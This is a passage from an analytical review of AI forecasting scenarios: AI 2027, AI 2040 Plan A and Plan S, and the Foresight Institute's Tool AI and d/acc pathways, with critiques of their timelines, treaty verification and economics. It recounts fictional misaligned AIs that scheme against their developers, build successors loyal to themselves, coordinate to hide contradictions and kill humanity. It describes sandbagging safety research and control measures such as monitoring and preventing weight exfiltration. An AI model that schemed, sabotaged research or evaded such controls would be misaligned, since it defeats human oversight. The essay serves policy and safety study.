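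OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, but the executives hesitate. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders, including OpenBrain executives, who hold some of its ten votes. The committee then considers what to do about Agent-4.

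The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

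The committee would have little reason to refuse a few months of tests if DeepCent were not so close behind, but a pause long enough to learn much could use up the whole lead. The argument for continuing also depends on the assumption that China will control the result if America loses the race. But in both endings DeepCent's model turns out to be misaligned, so China would not have controlled it. The committee had some reason to suspect this, since DeepCent built on a stolen OpenBrain model and had less expertise in alignment.

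China is also willing to talk. It approaches American diplomats about arms control in August, without success. In the race ending, it offers large concessions in November, when it is three months behind. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The Americans therefore refuse to negotiate because their lead is growing, even though they also refuse to pause because it is small.

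In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue after some quick fixes, which fail. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 soon becomes the government's most trusted adviser. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty under which both countries hand control to a jointly designed AI. The treaty is really a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

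### What has to go right

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of the model, which contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their answers. These contradictions give the researchers the proof they lacked, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

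The next model, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that time. It is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its thoughts and it cannot plot without being noticed. The researchers use it to try out training methods, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. It has taken them about three months to get a model they can trust.

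By December this work has used up OpenBrain's whole lead. Using up a lead on safety is sometimes called "burning" it. OpenBrain recovers because the president uses an emergency production law to give it most of the computing power of five trailing American companies. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, about five times DeepCent's share. The transfer works only because the rival chief executives cooperate in return for a place in the new organisation.

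Other people also have to hold back. China considers going to war over its growing disadvantage but does not. Some members of the enlarged committee fantasise about using the AI to seize power but hesitate, partly because they fear betrayal and partly because secret loyalties are harder to hide in a model whose thoughts people can read. The committee then makes all conversations with the AI visible to every member.

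The caution ends in February 2028, when the president chooses to race China again. By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, and AI systems wrote most of its safety case. Some researchers beg for more time and don't get it. The superintelligence turns out to be aligned, though its Chinese counterpart is not. The two AIs agree on a treaty, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup, and people settle the solar system under a world government that America dominates. The ending leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power.

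The October vote is an optimistic assumption about what decision-makers would do, but most of the later decisions are more ordinary, and the good outcome depends heavily on the technology. The AI Futures Project says the ending involves "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and a good deal of luck.

This is still more useful to a company than Take-off, in which executives dismiss a similar warning before the story splits. But neither ending of AI 2027 shows what happens if the committee slows down and the researchers still fail to align the model. In that case, OpenBrain might have a transparent but misaligned model in January 2028, with no lead and no idea how to fix it. A board considering a pause would probably want to read that scenario first.

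### The story and its supplements

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering timelines, the speed of progress once AI has automated coding, computing power, the goals AI systems might have, and security. Kokotajlo later said, after going over the history with Lifland, that the team worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months and revised each in light of the other.

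Some supplements shaped the story more than others. The story used the computing power figures directly, and early work on AI goals largely determined the goals of its misaligned models. The security research mostly confirmed that China could plausibly steal a model's weights, and the timelines model served mainly as a check.

Kokotajlo originally placed AGI in 2027 because that was his median, the year by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving. He based this on general arguments and a crude early model. More modelling and new evidence later moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would take a lot of time without changing its implications.

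At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 55 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls after 2029. The team explained this distinction in a footnote, and added a more prominent note in November 2025 because people kept missing it. The chance that events follow the whole plot is much lower than the chance that AGI arrives in 2027, though a vivid story can easily seem more likely than it is. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of the whole plot happening was extremely small.

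### The quarrel over the curve

The timelines model estimates when a developer will have a superhuman coder, the stage Agent-3 reaches in March 2027. One of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and finds the longest tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The model uses a success rate of 80 per cent and starts in 2025 with tasks of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle ten-year tasks, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six-week tasks would be enough.

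The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to each of two curves, one where the task length doubles every 4.5 months and another where each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist writing as titotal went through the code and objected mainly to the second curve.

The doubling times on that curve are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. An endless series of them adds up to 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years. The table shows how many months each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to various targets, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The figures leave out the further speed-up that the model adds for AI's help with research.

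| Task length required | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years | 238 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, the difficulty of a superhuman coder's job hardly matters, and the starting point matters surprisingly little. titotal reports that when one reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10 per cent figure matters a great deal, but the original model included no uncertainty about it.

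titotal allows that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but found the evidence for it weak. The team had argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks requires few extra skills. titotal thought an amateur could get through a week's coding by following tutorials, whereas a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. The team also pointed out that the METR trend had recently sped up. That rested on few data points, and it might have been a one-off gain or a move to a faster constant rate.

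The team also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that this counted against its case, because shorter delays would make recent progress look faster than it really was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a graph the team had publicised that did not show a typical run of the model. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea behind it, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that forecasters have to estimate important factors even without data on them. They said someone who was sure that progress would not speed up in this way, but accepted the rest of the model, would still get a more than 10 per cent chance of a superhuman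 coder by the end of 2027.

By then Lifland had revised the model, which now gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25 to 40 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The two at first wrote that the criticism would not move their overall median much, but later corrected this to say it might. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees with titotal that the gaps in the model were worth probing, but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

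titotal is right about the curve. If a model gives nearly the same date for a six-week task and a ten-year one, the date comes mostly from an assumption that the forecasters picked by judgement. Lifland accepts that the number of such choices is a reason to distrust the forecast. Their judgement may still be good, but the model adds less support to it than the graphs suggest. The plot suffers less than the date, since a committee could face the same choice about a suspect model in 2031.

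### The record so far

The best evidence for the team's judgement is Kokotajlo's 2021 timeline, "What 2026 Looks Like". It probably grew out of a workshop at which people wrote short stories about the future of AI, and he estimates that he worked on it half-time for about two months. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting several developments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, including American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step.

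This is the team's verdict on its own director. Sun, who doubts many of the predictions in AI 2027, also thought the earlier piece resembled the world of 2025 in some ways. Kokotajlo told her that he had got a number of things wrong and that dozens of other people could have done as well if they had taken the time to write. The 2021 timeline stops at 2026, so it is weak evidence of whether he can predict an intelligence explosion. The team considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that its games start in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

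AI 2027 included figures that people could soon check. For mid-2025, the team predicted a score of 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. It also expected AI companies' revenues to triple during 2025. The team later graded its own 2025 predictions and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

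At that pace, the superhuman coder forecast for 23 months after publication would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028, and the superintelligence forecast for December 2027 would arrive around May 2029. This calculation is crude because most of the acceleration in the scenario comes after AI has taken over the research, and nobody has yet been able to check that part of the forecast.

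In July 2025 the AI 2027 team reported that updates to its timelines model had pushed the model's median forecast back by a year and a half, though the team still considered a superhuman coder in 2027 a serious possibility.

The AI 2027 team also reconsidered OpenBrain's dominance in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the new scenario gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. That would make the committee's decision harder. If OpenBrain stopped using Agent-4 in October, a competitor could have an equally capable model by November, perhaps with the same flaw and with no committee to stop it. The president would then have to bring the other companies under control before the pause, rather than up to a month after it, as in the slowdown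 ending.

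## AI 2040 Plan A, in which the United States decides well

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its recommendations in July 2026 as another scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* is the most detailed of the scenarios that are optimistic about decisions, with a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements.

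The six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, recommend the American government's actions in the story but do not expect them to happen. They present the consequences of those actions as a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the story has America make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have an incentive to. Alexander wrote some passages but is not a named author, and his account is his own.

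The authors have revised the text since its launch, so figures from different dates do not always match. Alexander wrote in July, whereas *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column that a Japanese consultancy produced with the help of AI, gives figures from the version online on 4 October. In that version, the authors' estimates of the chance that Plan A would happen ranged from 3 to 15 per cent.

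### Writing the story in which a policy works

The team wrote a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible story in which the policy works. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives several examples, including the goal, which many people share, of America beating China to AGI. An author who writes that story has to decide what America does next, while China is still a year behind and racing to catch up, and often nobody has decided this.

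Making developers legally liable for harm may do little to change their decisions when a rival is close behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 and has a rival two months behind it, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects its choice. The team accepts that liability could still help against other dangers, such as misuse.

Throughout the story, the author asks, "is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the constraints it faces. Suppose two countries sign a treaty in 2029 and both still comply with it in 2033. The author has to work out what either could gain by cheating that year, whether the other would notice, and why it has not cheated already. If the author can't find a good explanation for why both still comply, the treaty depends on an optimistic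 assumption that the author had not noticed.

The team's own draft had a more basic fault. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but a robust agreement needed verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. This also changed which real-world policies they thought most urgent.

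One reader objected that the equilibrium question makes little sense for a leader like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to them to follow ego or whim. The method allows actors to behave irrationally, as long as the author gives the reason. This rule is sensible for ignorance or poor coordination, but it helps less with whims, because an author can insert them anywhere to get the ending they want.

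The team compares a plausible success story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The client needs to see the blueprint but should not treat it as sufficient, and the team likewise does not claim that a plausible success story proves a policy is good.

Plan A passes this test only in part, because it assumes that the United States acts well. That assumption is reasonable in advice to the American government, which has to treat its own choices as open. But the United States in this scenario includes two parties, several competing companies and the winners of the 2032 and 2036 elections, and each of them has incentives too.

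### From 2027 to 2040

Without a deal, the companies in the story would have automated AI research in 2030. The launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also puts superintelligence in 2030, but in the October version, which the table follows, a full-speed race reaches it in early 2031. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread this development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

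| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency act that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest election issue, and data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts; companies declare their chips and stop all new training |
| 2030 | Research restarts under four principles |
| 2032 | Economic output grows by about 50 per cent in a year |
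| 2034 | The world has the computing power of 60 billion H100 chips, and each side can destroy the other's |
| 2035 | AI matches the top experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2038–39 | Alignment becomes a science, and people begin to trust AI systems |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and developers resume a careful approach to superintelligence |

In the scenario, most of the world joins the agreement in its first year, forming the Consortium. The Consortium's first principle is to buy time by slowing down whenever high confidence in safety requires it. The second is total research transparency, which means developers make almost all AI research public, while customers' use of the finished models stays private. Rival companies and outside auditors can then see how a developer trained its model and look for hidden loyalties.

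The third principle is to spread AI broadly. Once the methods are public and the leaders must slow down, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up. The fourth, reversibility, means improving AI mainly by using more computing power instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

### A president who ends the race

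In the story, several alarming advances persuade the American government that it is losing control. Analysts still insist that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down alone. The president then offers China a joint slowdown, which few leaders of a winning side would do. American companies also have to open up their research, which Kokotajlo expects them to dislike, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the *Washington Post*.

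A crisis is supposed to make Plan A possible. Kokotajlo thinks an American president will at some point panic about AI, and he wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then. The plan could build on some existing public support. In a poll reported by Fortune (2025), 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development.

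The poll accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show this, because someone can reject unregulated development without having a view on a race. The reported figures also do not show how much voters would give up for slower progress.

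Semafor's *View* said the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the team was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling. Alexander describes Plan A as a minimum standard for judging politicians. Voters can ask whether a politician has any vision of where AI is heading and, if so, whether it is as good as this one. Both replies are reasons to publish the plan even if it is unlikely to happen, but they don't improve its chances.

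A reader of the launch post objected that if voters become frightened enough of AI to make it the main election issue, the simplest promise a candidate can make is to take over the AI companies. The reader thought the government already had the legal authority to do this. A government that believed superintelligence was coming would probably not leave it in private hands. AI 2040 includes a version of this in Plan B, where the president merges the leading American projects and sabotages China's, but Plan A leaves the companies private.

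This is probably the weakest step in the story. A crisis makes a president more likely to do something drastic, but nationalising the companies or racing harder would also be drastic. AI 2040 Plan A expresses the hope that AI forecasters, trusted by voters and politicians, will improve later decisions, but they cannot help much with the 2029 decision, which has to come first.

### Why China would agree

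The good-choices rule doesn't apply to China, so "AI 2040 Plan A" had to give it reasons to sign. In the story, China shares many of the United States' worries, including unrest, lost jobs and a superintelligence that nobody controls. It also fears what the United States might do to it after getting superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

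But the United States and China are tied only in how capable their AI systems can be. They work under the same ceiling and raise it together. In the October version, the United States gets 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 per cent, and the rest of the world 45 per cent. In an economy that runs on AI, these shares could matter as much as the ceiling.

In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America would grow about nine times as much as China over ten years and could easily crush it. To prevent a new arms race over economic growth, the agreement confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

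Whether China would accept 20 per cent depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. It might well sign if it thought it was about to lose for good, but it might prefer to wait if it thought it could keep up by stealing or copying American models, as DeepCent does in AI 2027. Semafor noted that China's top diplomat had spoken of "accelerating" the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, but joining such a body is much easier than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

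According to Hamamoto, the authors wrote in August 2026 that it might in reality be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into an international agreement. They argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal.

### Checking a rival's data centres

The two governments still don't trust each other after signing, so the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. It therefore regulates hardware, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and training a leading model takes so many chips that the data centres are visible from space.

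The first year's checks are crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) declare them, and inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. Nobody may start a new training run. Existing models keep running while engineers fit the data centres with devices that check for forbidden training.

A complete halt is fairly easy to check in this way. To restart research, each side also has to see what the other is training without learning too much else, and Alexander estimates that the technology for this would take one to two years to get ready. The United States decides well if it pays for that technology early and then lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In AI 2040's Plan C, it refuses to let them in and the negotiations fail.

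The verification also has to keep working as the world changes. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought doubts that it could be reliable enough against a government trying to defeat it. Such a government could tamper with the monitoring equipment or find indirect ways around it, and could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. Forethought suggests building restrictions into AI systems worldwide so that they refuse such work, though a government planning to cheat would have a strong incentive to remove those restrictions.

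Once a breach is detected, someone also has to stop the country that cheated. AI 2040 Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each superpower builds its new data centres where the other could most easily attack them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed, leaving both countries with little compute to race with.

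Forethought objects that a delay of even a few days could be fatal. A country planning to cheat could prepare to disrupt its rival's forces, fly in troops to defend its data centres, and secretly disable any shutdown mechanisms in the chips. One remedy would be to ban every country, including the United States, from keeping forces near the country that hosts its data centres. That would help, but Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host the data centres knowing that any such war would start there.

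The danger grows because the plan holds back AI's capability while chips accumulate. In the October version, 2,800 H100-equivalents make up 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power in the agreement's first year, so the total is about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. A country that broke the agreement at that point would start with far more computing power than anyone had in 2029, and with AI systems nearly as good as the best human researchers.

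Two of the scenario's authors, Dean and Larsen (2026), have since proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log what it uses its chips for, to help verify a slowdown. They argue that their basic method is not robust enough, since companies would be under strong pressure to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

### Chips that nobody can find

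Inspectors can only watch the chips they know about. Alexander wrote in July that the team expected to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly from the size of data centres and manufacturers' customer records. In the October version, each side ends the first year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Satellite images later reveal half of the missing chips, and the governments offer money and legal amnesty for the rest.

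Half a per cent of 280 million H100-equivalents is still 1.4 million, which would be worth about $9 billion at the October version's price for smaller holdings.

Smuggling makes the customer records less reliable than they look. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China four years after the United States began to control their export. The routes ran through university purchases and resale in Southeast Asia. Analysts can therefore find some smuggling routes from documents, even without China's help, but they can't tell from the documents how many routes they have missed.

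AI 2040 Plan A's main defence is that a hidden project would be slow. Alexander reports its estimate that a country secretly using 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within that time.

That estimate depends heavily on how much research slows down when chips are scarce. In a full-speed race, the October version allows about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. If the pace of research were strictly proportional to computing power, a year's work with all the world's chips would take 67 years with 1.5 per cent of them. If it were proportional to the square root of computing power, the same work would take about eight years, and a project that started in 2030 could finish before 2040. Both figures are somewhat high, because the racing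 companies would not be using every chip in the world. The authors' model is much more detailed than this calculation, but it also depends on an assumed relationship between computing power and the pace of research.

### How long the deal can hold

Alexander considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before a new American president withdrew. In Plan A, both countries have to keep a much more intrusive agreement for over ten years. The story assumes that the United States will not withdraw first, although it did so from the Iran agreement.

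In response, "AI 2040 Plan A" proposes using the time quickly. Developers raise the capability ceiling as fast as they safely can until 2035, then spend about five years using expert-level AI to work on alignment. Once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems control over things like nuclear weapons, so that no later government can wreck the agreement by force. People would still decide ordinary policy.

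Better algorithms could undermine the agreement even if both governments keep it. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only a university's computers, and once that is true of dangerous AI, any country could hide the necessary hardware. Some critics think this could happen soon because they expect researchers, perhaps in a small laboratory, to discover a far more efficient way for machines to learn.

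Research transparency could make this worse, since anyone with hidden chips could read the discovery as soon as it was published. AI 2040 replies that the Consortium would steer developers towards more computing power and away from new algorithms. Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret. But the search for better algorithms has not always depended on secrecy. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and researchers often publish to build their reputations.

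Critics who take this risk most seriously want legal limits on sharing AI research, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's second principle. They have a point, because hidden projects and small laboratories would gain most from publication. But secrecy would make it harder for countries to check one another and for outside researchers to notice a dangerous model. Plan A is the better choice as long as computing power remains the main obstacle to building dangerous AI, but it probably fails if that changes well before 2040.

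### Getting safety research from AI that people don't trust

By the mid-2030s, AI systems as capable as top human experts do most of the research on aligning their successors. People do not yet know whether these systems are themselves aligned. A misaligned system might do poor work on purpose, or propose a method that would make its successors loyal to it, as Agent-4 plans to do in AI 2027.

At first the plan relies on control, meaning measures that would let even a hostile system do little damage. The AI systems run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. Other AI systems, from other companies and countries, monitor everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers deliberately train some models to be misaligned and study what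 they try. If a system makes progress towards escaping, people are prepared to bargain with it.

This depends on developers keeping models whose written reasoning people can read, which OpenBrain did not do. Developers in Plan A keep them because nobody is racing to replace them with faster but less readable ones. They also stop making models more capable once they reach the level of top experts, since AI 2040 Plan A does not expect these controls to work on a superintelligence.

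Control measures don't guarantee good research, however. If thousands of AI systems propose an alignment method that people only partly understand, someone still has to decide whether it works. Checking one system's work with systems from other companies helps if their flaws differ, but they may share some flaws, especially once all developers use the same published methods. In the scenario, control is already starting to reach its limits by 2035.

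Plan A relies mainly on having more time. Over several years, people can test small claims first, give the systems more responsibility as the results hold up, and perhaps replace today's models with a kind of AI whose behaviour researchers can prove things about. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain had about three months for this. AI 2040 does not claim that the extra time makes the plan safe. In the October version, the authors' individual estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over even under Plan A are roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

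### Who gets the money

In the October version, AI systems and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. The share of people with a job falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038. Most people would then need an income that does not depend on work, so the American government charges fees for permits to run chips and robots and distributes most of the money among all American adults.

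The figures for this Citizen's Dividend vary. In Alexander's launch account, it starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In the October version, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars, and by 2040 the minimum income is $10 million. Larsen and Dean discuss the same $1 million and $10 million figures in the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. The larger sums would be hard to spend in today's economy, but Plan A predicts that automation will make most goods very cheap and land more expensive.

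Hamamoto summarises criticism from James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that output could grow by 50 per cent in one year. He thinks even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. That would mean growth of about 8.4 per cent a year, compared with the usual American rate of around 3 per cent. He also asks whether the public would accept so few people having jobs.

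AI 2040 Plan A presents its numbers, which come from its own economic model, as uncertain, but expresses confidence that AI will transform the economy. This is a fair defence of the general idea. A smaller dividend would still be worth paying, and the inspection of data centres doesn't depend on the dividend reaching $1 million. But the plan also relies partly on the promised wealth to win public support, and a dividend that grew slowly while jobs disappeared quickly could turn voters against the agreement.

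The dividend is also very unequal between countries. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. An American receives nearly 38 times as much in 2032 and about 111 times as much in 2035. "AI 2040 Plan A" calls this a concession to political reality and does not defend it as fair. In this scenario the United States makes the good decisions, and American voters have to like the result.

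### Plan S, an indefinite halt

Some people who share the fears behind Plan A think it does not go far enough. They want the world to stop developing more capable AI until it knows how to do so safely. AI 2040 includes this option as Plan S. In the October version, a new president declares that nobody should build a "god" and asks for a worldwide moratorium, and China agrees.

Inspectors then track most AI chips to make sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and governments ban research into better algorithms. People keep the AI they already have and can use about twice as much of it, because the chips that had been training new models now run existing ones. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress is at least ten times slower than before the halt.

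Part of the case for Plan S is that it is simpler. Its regulators have to check that nobody is training large models, while Plan A's regulators have to decide repeatedly how much capability is safe, and may get it wrong. Under Plan S, nobody has to rely on expert-level AI to do honest research on its own successors. Developers also have less reason to build the enormous stock of chips that worries Forethought.

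AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It favors Plan A because it predicts that a halt would collapse within about ten years. By then, researchers would have learned less about alignment because they would not have had more capable systems to study, and the race would restart from a worse position.

This argument is less decisive than it seems, because Plan A could collapse too. If it broke down in 2036, the world would know more about alignment, but it would also have AI systems as good as the best experts and more than 200 times the computing power of 2029. If Plan S broke down in the same year, developers would start with systems not much better than those of 2029, and might have more time to notice what was going wrong.

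Dismantling the most advanced chip factories and the machines that supply them would make a halt last longer, because a government that wanted to resume the race would first have to rebuild an industry. But it would also make any hidden chips much more valuable. In Plan A, a secret project competes with a world full of legal AI, but after a dismantling it might have no competition.

AI 2040 Plan A says the choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is. Someone who thought alignment needed fifty years of research would see little use in a plan to finish by 2040.

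### What slowing down could cost

Other critics think Plan A is already too slow. AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and every year of delay postpones those benefits. Alexander takes this seriously, since he thinks attempts to hold back technology have usually caused poverty and death. He also expects other risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, to add up the longer AI is delayed.

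Alexander's answer is that Plan A is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In his account, people get a cure for cancer by 2035 and economic growth of over 100 per cent in some years, much more than most enthusiasts for fast progress expect. This answer works if AI is about to become as powerful as the scenario assumes. Alexander says that if the world is only on course for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. But it would matter to people waiting for those inventions, who would have lived with a halt to training and years of restrictions for nothing.

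The loss may be smaller than it sounds. According to Semafor, businesses could spend years finding uses for existing AI even if frontier development stopped immediately, as long as they had enough data centres to run it.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They therefore look for policies that would have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. That would exclude a worldwide halt to training but includes faster work on verification technology, which they recommend so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they ever needed one. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to have more leverage in any negotiations.

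## Tool AI and decentralised defence, two hopeful scenarios from the Foresight Institute

AI 2040's Plan A, the verified slowdown by the United States and China, only postpones superintelligence. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published two scenarios in which people aim for something other than superintelligence. In the Tool AI pathway, society develops powerful systems with limited agency and gets many of the benefits of AGI without building it. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration) pathway, many separate groups drive progress and favour technology that protects people. The project's website, *AI Pathways*, adds a fourth d for "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others.

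Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, using expert interviews and several rounds of comments. Each scenario had thirteen contributors, with no overlap. The Tool AI group included the economist Anton Korinek and Anthony Aguirre, now head of the Future of Life Institute. The d/acc group included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who came up with the idea of d/acc. Unlike the Centre for Future Generations, Foresight consulted people from industry, including staff from Anthropic and Google. Several of the d/acc contributors run projects of the kind their scenario favours, such as open-source machinery, so they know the details well but may be less inclined to doubt the scenario as a whole.

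Both scenarios run to 2035. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, an announcement on LessWrong, calls them starting points for criticism and "not predictions or endorsements". They are closest to normative scenarios, because their authors chose two futures that people often mention and asked what it would take to reach them. The authors meant each scenario to be plausible under specific conditions.

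A scenario of this kind can show that a path can be described without contradiction, which is useful because people often discuss the race to AGI as if no other course existed. To judge whether anyone has a reason to take that path, which the scenario cannot show, a reader has to ask who would make each decision and what they would lose by making it.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions, open until 2030, about milestones in both futures. The answers will show whether the world is moving toward either future, though a missed milestone would not prove that future impossible.

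### A world of tools

A person using a tool decides what happens next. For example, a chemist might ask a tool for molecules with certain properties, look at ten candidates and choose one to make. An agent with the same goal would choose the molecule itself, order the chemicals, book the laboratory and use the results to try again. The tools in Foresight's scenario are often narrow and speed up work without replacing human judgement.

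The scenario starts in 2025, with companies heading for AGI by default. Society then chooses to expand tool AI instead. Research and production speed up while people keep making the decisions. Machines still do more of the work than before, so national and regional funds hold shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. Poverty is still a problem in this scenario, and people give up some speed because systems that wait for approval work more slowly.

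Legislators would have to create these funds, and some in the United States have tried. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* describes a Senate bill that would make certain AI companies give a 50 per cent stake to a public fund, which would pay the public directly as the fund grew. Voters might like the payments, but the companies and their shareholders could challenge the law as unconstitutional.

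The bill would also give the government voting rights and seats on company boards, which it could use to steer the companies towards tool AI. But a public fund that owns robot fleets earns more when robots replace more people, so a government that ordered its companies to build less profitable systems would cut its citizens' dividends.

The case for choosing tools comes mainly from Aguirre. His essay *Keep The Future Human* argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI, and that people can probably, in principle, control these tools. He does not think the same kind of control is possible with superintelligence, and on the podcast Clearer Thinking he compared a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors.

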